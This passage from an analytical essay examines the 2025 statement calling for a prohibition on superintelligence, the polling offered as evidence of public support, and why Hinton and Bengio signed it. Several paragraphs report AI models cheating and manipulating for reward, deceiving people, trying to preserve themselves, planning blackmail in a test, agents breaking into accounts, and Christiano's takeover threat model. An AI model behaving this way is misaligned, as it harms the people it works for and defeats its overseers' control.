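In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer suggested a more encouraging precedent (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A British committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, and the rule helped to set a standard around the world long before research had reached that point. The committee shows that a small group can set a limit early and have others respect it. However, a limit counted in days is easy to apply, and nobody has proposed one as clear for AI.

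Russell's remark that the 2025 statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" depends on these conditions. Regulators require proof of safety for new medicines, but a drug company may develop its product and test it on volunteers while it gathers the evidence. The signatories want to prohibit development itself, and they named no agency that a developer could apply to. Without an agency, a standard of evidence or a right to a decision, a safety requirement works much like an ordinary ban. By September 2026, Russell was calling for a law to prohibit superintelligence.

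Other signatories understood "prohibition" differently. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* explains why a couple who had stayed away from earlier "pause AI" appeals signed this one, and describes it as a call for "a pause". In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI counts the same statement as support for an international ban and insists that only slowing down would do "nothing" about extinction. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, addresses the objection of people who would never support a permanent ban. One reply is that they should be willing to ally with those who would. That is a reasonable way to build a coalition, but its members might disagree as soon as somebody claimed to have met the first condition.

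### What would count as public buy-in?

The Future of Life Institute's evidence on the second condition is a poll of 2,000 American adults, which it conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) on 19 October, three days before the statement. The institute campaigns on this issue and paid for the poll, so it could choose the questions and the release date. The wording of the questions therefore deserves more attention than usual.

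The institute summarised the main results as follows:

- 64% wanted no superhuman AI "until it is proven safe and controllable", or wanted nobody to build it at all.
- 73% supported "robust regulation" of AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development".

With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error on the 64% is only about two percentage points either way. The institute's description of the result is a bigger problem. Its press release said the 64% think superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". That wording is closer to the statement's first condition than the poll's own summary is, and it omits that some of the 64% said never. This matters for the second condition because people who want proof might one day be persuaded, while those who said never have already refused. The combined figure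 doesn't show how many people are in each group.

Tegmark claimed in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He evidently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development from 100%. The 95% therefore includes people who had no opinion and people who want AI to advance quickly with a few rules. Since 12% opposed strong regulation and only 5% liked the status quo, at least 7% of the sample did both: they opposed strong regulation and still count towards the 95%. The claim is defensible if "race" means exactly what the 5% chose. But the relevant figure for support for the statement is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

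Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) describes the 73% as support for "slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI", so it is not evidence for a ban. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of the sample supported regulated development of advanced AI and also opposed superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe. These respondents may have been distinguishing between the two, as the signatories do, or just agreeing with anything that sounded careful.

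No independent poll is closely comparable, but Monmouth University asked Americans related questions in early 2023. According to AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Support for an agency was well below the institute's 73%, but the questions differed and the polls were more than two years apart, so the gap doesn't show that the institute's wording inflated its result. Monmouth's poll does suggest that the institute did not create the public's unease. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, based on another American survey, also found support for slowing AI down. Neither survey shows much about how many people would want to prohibit superintelligence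 after hearing the arguments on both sides.

Most of the institute's respondents expect superhuman AI to arrive, and the largest group expects it to come with minimal safeguards. Like Hinton, many of them apparently oppose superhuman AI but don't believe anyone will prevent it.

The statement doesn't specify how much support would be "strong", how to measure it, or which public has to give it. A poll of Americans can hardly settle the question for people in India or Brazil, who would face the same danger. One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI almost indefinitely. Most inventions never had to meet them, so their history is not much of a guide. But public opinion can stay hostile after experts are satisfied. In much of Europe, shoppers kept refusing genetically modified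 food long after most scientists had judged it safe to eat. If people felt the same way about superintelligence, the ban would outlast the scientists' doubts. Bengio, who thinks the public is entitled to decide, could accept that more easily than a signatory worried only about safety.

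## What explains the change between 2023 and 2025

Bengio signed both appeals, so what needs explaining in his case is why he wanted something different stopped, and for a different reason. Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in May 2023 and endorsed a prohibition in October 2025, and he does not seem to have told any interviewer why. Five explanations are plausible, and each predicts something about what the two men said before and after they signed:

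- The request changed. In that case either man could have signed the 2025 statement in 2023, and Hinton's view of halting ordinary AI should have stayed the same after October 2025.
- They came to think the danger was greater or nearer. Their estimates should then have moved noticeably between the two appeals.
- They came to think a halt was more feasible. Hinton should then have sounded more hopeful about stopping AI before he signed.
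- Hinton became free to speak. His objections to the pause letter should then have ended when he left Google.
- Hinton came to see signing as Bengio did, as a way to move the public. He should then have been calling for public pressure before he signed, and he could have gone on expecting companies to build superintelligence anyway.

More than one of these can be true, and the same explanation need not fit both men.

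### What they expected, and when

| | When AI will match or surpass people | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | None given with the forecast |
| Bengio, July and August 2023 | 5 to 20 years | About 20% chance of catastrophe |
| Hinton, April 2025 | 10 years or less | 10 to 20% chance of a takeover |
| Bengio, October 2025 | Better than most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years | None given with the forecast |
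| Hinton, November 2026 | 3 to 10 years | More than 10% chance of extinction within a decade |

Hinton's biggest change of mind came before he called the pause unrealistic, so it cannot explain why he later signed something stronger. In the New York Times interview that announced his departure from Google, he said he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. At the EmTech conference that week, according to Coconote, he said he had changed his mind "completely" over the last few months. He had thought computer models were not as good as the brain, and had come to think they probably worked in a different way. He gave much the same account in November 2026, saying he had long thought AI far more intelligent than people was in the very distant future, but "I no longer think that. I think it's very close" (Linda Ikeji's Blog, *AI could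 wipe out humans in the next three years*, 2026).

His forecast did get a little shorter after that. On 3 May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that in April 2025 he gave artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with humanlike abilities, 10 years or less. Two years had passed, so his old forecast, if unchanged, would have become 3 to 18 years, and he had brought the far end forward by about eight years. Part of that may be due to the different target, since a system with humanlike abilities should arrive before one that surpasses people. But he also said that AI had developed faster than he had expected and that he found the progress of agents particularly frightening.

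Hinton's estimate of the risk has hardly changed. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In April 2025 he gave the same range, which he called a "wild guess", for the chance of AI taking over, and in September 2026 he gave it again for catastrophic harm. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reported that in November 2026 he endorsed other researchers' estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

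These figures cover different outcomes over different periods, so an estimate can stay the same even when the belief behind it has changed. For example, if the yearly risk is constant, a total risk of 15% means about 0.5% a year over thirty years, but about 1.6% a year, three times as high, over ten. Hinton probably does not intend anyone to do this arithmetic, though. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said in October 2026, as quoted by Common Dreams.

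New evidence about how AI systems behave also appeared between the two appeals. In 2023 the argument that AI might resist control was mostly theoretical. By July 2025 Hinton was citing a test in which a model planned blackmail, and Wood reports that in 2026 he also mentioned models that had become deceptive. When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he described it as a response to evidence that the most advanced models were already deceiving people and trying to preserve themselves. These findings came early enough to have influenced both signatures, but neither man has said that they were the reason he signed.

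### Bengio

Fortune (2023) reported in May that Bengio had warned for years about near-term problems such as disrupted job markets, automated weapons and biased data, and that his growing concern had led him to join the call for a pause. This matches his own post about the letter. His emphasis shifted from misuse towards loss of control within about three months of his first signature, more than two years before his second.

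Bengio's view of what should be stopped had changed almost as early. He was already open to a ban with no end date in May 2023, so it is a fairly safe inference that he would have signed something like the 2025 statement that summer if anyone had offered it. The two texts he signed therefore differ mostly because the Future of Life Institute asked for different things.

Bengio's forecasts moved in the same direction as Hinton's. In August 2023 he forecast five to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, and the "few years" in his 2025 comment is close to the early end of that range. The comparison is loose, because AI can outperform most people at most tasks and still fall well short of the best people.

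Bengio's beliefs about the danger do more to explain why his demands grew stronger than why he was willing to sign. When he called for a stop to training in November 2026, he said recent events had led him to expect trouble earlier. He never made feasibility a condition for signing, since he had signed in 2023 with little hope that the companies would comply.

### Hinton's job and his doubts about stopping

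Fortune noted that Bengio was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant. He is a rough comparison for Hinton because he had similar expertise and fears but no corporate employer to protect. If Google kept Hinton from signing the letter, he should have moved towards Bengio's view of it once he resigned, but he did not.

A weaker version of this explanation is that leaving Google freed Hinton to criticise it only gradually. People can stay loyal to an employer after they leave, and Hinton was still praising Google's conduct on the day the news broke. By autumn 2026 he was much harsher about Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, but none of them runs Google, so this is poor evidence for the explanation.

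It seems unlikely that Hinton had become more hopeful about stopping AI when he signed the statement. He saw no chance of it on 24 July 2025 and had signed by 22 October, so he would have had to change his mind within three months. He also seems to have developed his idea about maternal instincts around that time, since he told Zhao in December that he had held it for only a few months. In it, people do not control superintelligent AI: "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother." He would have had less reason to work out how to live under a superintelligence if he had just become confident that governments could prevent one.

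The best evidence to the contrary is the clip from November 2025, in which he said that stopping might become possible if the public knew enough, a condition that had not yet been met. He was still pessimistic about the companies in September 2026, when he told an Indian broadcaster that they say they want regulation, but "if you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it" (NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*).

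### Hinton and the public

Hinton had been moving towards public campaigning before he signed. In a 2024 interview reproduced by Today in the Markets, he said he was "just preaching the problem" and had no particular solution. He expected serious changes in policy only once scientists had reached a consensus, as with climate change. A statement meant to show how many experts oppose a race to superintelligence could help build that consensus.

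By April 2025 Hinton was more direct. He complained that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any, and said that the public had to "put pressure on governments to do something serious about it", as Nolan quotes him. He made the same point on the One Decision podcast in July. In September, a month before the statement appeared, he and Bengio signed the call for international red lines. By October he was supporting public appeals for action while still doubting that anyone would stop AI, a position much like Bengio's in March 2023.

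In a documentary released in 2026, he says that he has a duty to speak because his reputation makes him a spokesman, and that he must stake all of it on the warning, according to the Greek news site iefimerida. He was explaining why he speaks in public, which doesn't establish why he signed this particular text. But a man who thinks he should risk his reputation on a warning has less reason to avoid signing a demand that may fail.

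However, Hinton knew in May 2023 that an open letter could attract attention, and he still rejected the pause letter. By the end of that month he had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He was therefore already willing to use his name to influence opinion, provided he could defend what he signed.

The 2025 statement was easier for Hinton to defend than the pause letter, because it would not have stopped the uses of AI he valued and it resembled the advice he gave companies when he left Google. But it did not address his doubts about China and inspection. If he had applied his 2023 standard of realism strictly, he would not have signed the 2025 statement either.

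### A test from 2026

The change in the request does not fully explain Hinton's shift. He had treated a slowdown of ordinary AI as pointless, but in September 2026 he supported Dario Amodei's call to slow the improvement of AI models in general. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports his argument that the technology had reached the point where its development should be slowed. He pointed to agents that could break into other people's accounts and said, "They're getting smarter very quickly."

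By then, more than the wording of an appeal had affected what he would support, and he cited danger as the reason. But he was talking about the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which cannot have influenced a signature from October 2025.

The Hinton Lectures provided another test in November. The AI Safety Foundation, which Hinton co-founded, holds the series in Toronto, and from 9 to 11 November 2026 the speaker was Paul Christiano. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's judgements that made ChatGPT possible, and he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He was speaking only for himself. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years, by which he meant that they would decide what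 happens on Earth and that nobody could stop them. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.
2. Companies are getting AI to do AI research. If that works, each improvement will speed up the next.
3. The result could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster.
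4. Agents like that might come to treat people as an obstacle, and would probably win.

He regarded the Hugging Face attack as an early version of this. He thought it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. As evidence of how fast AI was improving, he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours each. AI systems had done fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year before and could now do about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Within two months he had also raised his estimate that progress would keep accelerating, from a 50% chance to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

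Some of the headlines left out Christiano's conditions. He said he had no model for calculating a probability and that any figure was a subjective opinion. His "coin flip" applied to a world that built AI as fast and as easily as it could, which he did not expect. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Still, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying there was already a material risk within six to 18 months. He thought companies should probably slow down straight away, until they had the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

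Hinton responded on 11 November. He said he was used to being the one who scared people by saying that AI might get smarter than them within 10 years, but Christiano was talking about the next 18 months, "And that's terrifying". Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reproduces a social media post claiming that Christiano had convinced Hinton timelines might be that short. But in his response Hinton only described Christiano's forecast and how it made him feel, and Amar Ujala gave Hinton's own estimate that week as three to ten years.

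Hinton had probably also heard the forecast before. Christiano gave reporters the same range of six to 18 months in October, at a session that Hinton introduced, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. That month Hinton told The Guardian that people had only "a couple of years to adapt" to the alien beings they were creating, as Constantin reported. So before the lectures, he already thought less time was left than he had said in 2025.

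On 13 November, Hinton spoke to the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states in Dublin. This was an obvious place to campaign for a halt, if a shorter forecast were enough to make him do so. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, said that Hinton argued strongly for global governance and regulation, and made it clear that he was a scientist and not a policy expert. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that he called on Europe to take the lead in setting up global governance. Neither mentions a ban or a halt in the remarks quoted in LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. This is weak evidence about exactly what Hinton said, because politicians may leave out proposals they dislike, but it suggests that greater alarm does not automatically lead to a demand to stop.

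A few days later he was blunter with Channel 4 News. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly in the "slow it down, fast" camp. He was not convinced when she asked him about Anthropic's argument that it has to keep going in case China gets there first. He wondered whether it was better to join a company that worries more about safety, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway".

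This is the clearest contrast with 2023, when Hinton gave China as his reason for not signing the pause letter. He may well still believe that China wouldn't stop, but that seems to matter less to him when he decides what to ask for. The word "anyway" suggests that he now thinks slowing down is worth attempting even if rivals carry on, which is close to how Bengio justified his signature in 2023. One word in an interview a year after the statement is limited evidence, but it suggests that he changed his view of signing rather than simply becoming optimistic about China.

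### The explanations compared

The table covers only Hinton, because Bengio was willing to sign both times. "Testimony" means something Hinton said or a source reported him saying, and "inference" means a conclusion drawn from what he said and did.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request changed | He could have signed the 2025 text in 2023, and would still dismiss a halt to ordinary AI | Testimony: in 2023 he wanted no scaling up until companies understood control. Inference: a ban on superintelligence spares most of the benefits he listed | Testimony: he backed a general slowdown in 2026. Inference: rivalry and secret research would obstruct either request |
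| The danger seemed greater or nearer | His estimates moved between the two appeals | Testimony: in 2025 he said AI had advanced faster than he expected, and he cited the blackmail test | Testimony: his main change of mind came in early 2023, before he rejected the pause |
| A halt seemed more feasible | He sounded more hopeful before signing | Testimony: in November 2025 he thought stopping might become possible if the public knew enough | Testimony: he saw no chance of stopping AI in July 2025 |
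| He became free to speak | He dropped his objections in May 2023 | Testimony: he avoided criticising AI companies while at Google | Testimony: he called a pause unrealistic after leaving |
| He came to sign in order to move the public | He called for public pressure before signing, and stayed pessimistic afterwards | Testimony: he called for such pressure in April and July 2025. Inference: he signed for that reason | Testimony: in 2023 he saw the publicity value of the pause letter and still rejected it |

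The most convincing explanation combines the change in what Hinton was asked to sign with his growing interest in moving the public. The 2025 statement made a demand he could defend on principle, and by then he had come to think that public pressure was the main hope of getting governments to act. The new wording does not answer his doubts about China and inspection, but those doubts matter less to someone who signs to influence opinion. The difference between the pause letter and the statement on extinction explains why he turned down the first but signed the second within the same month, which a wish to influence opinion does not explain.

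Greater fear probably made Hinton more willing to sign in 2025, but it better explains his support for a wider slowdown in 2026. To separate these influences, it helps to ask whether he would have signed a new six-month pause on training if the institute had offered him that instead in October 2025. His interviews from that summer suggest that he would have refused, while those from autumn 2026 suggest that by then he might have agreed.
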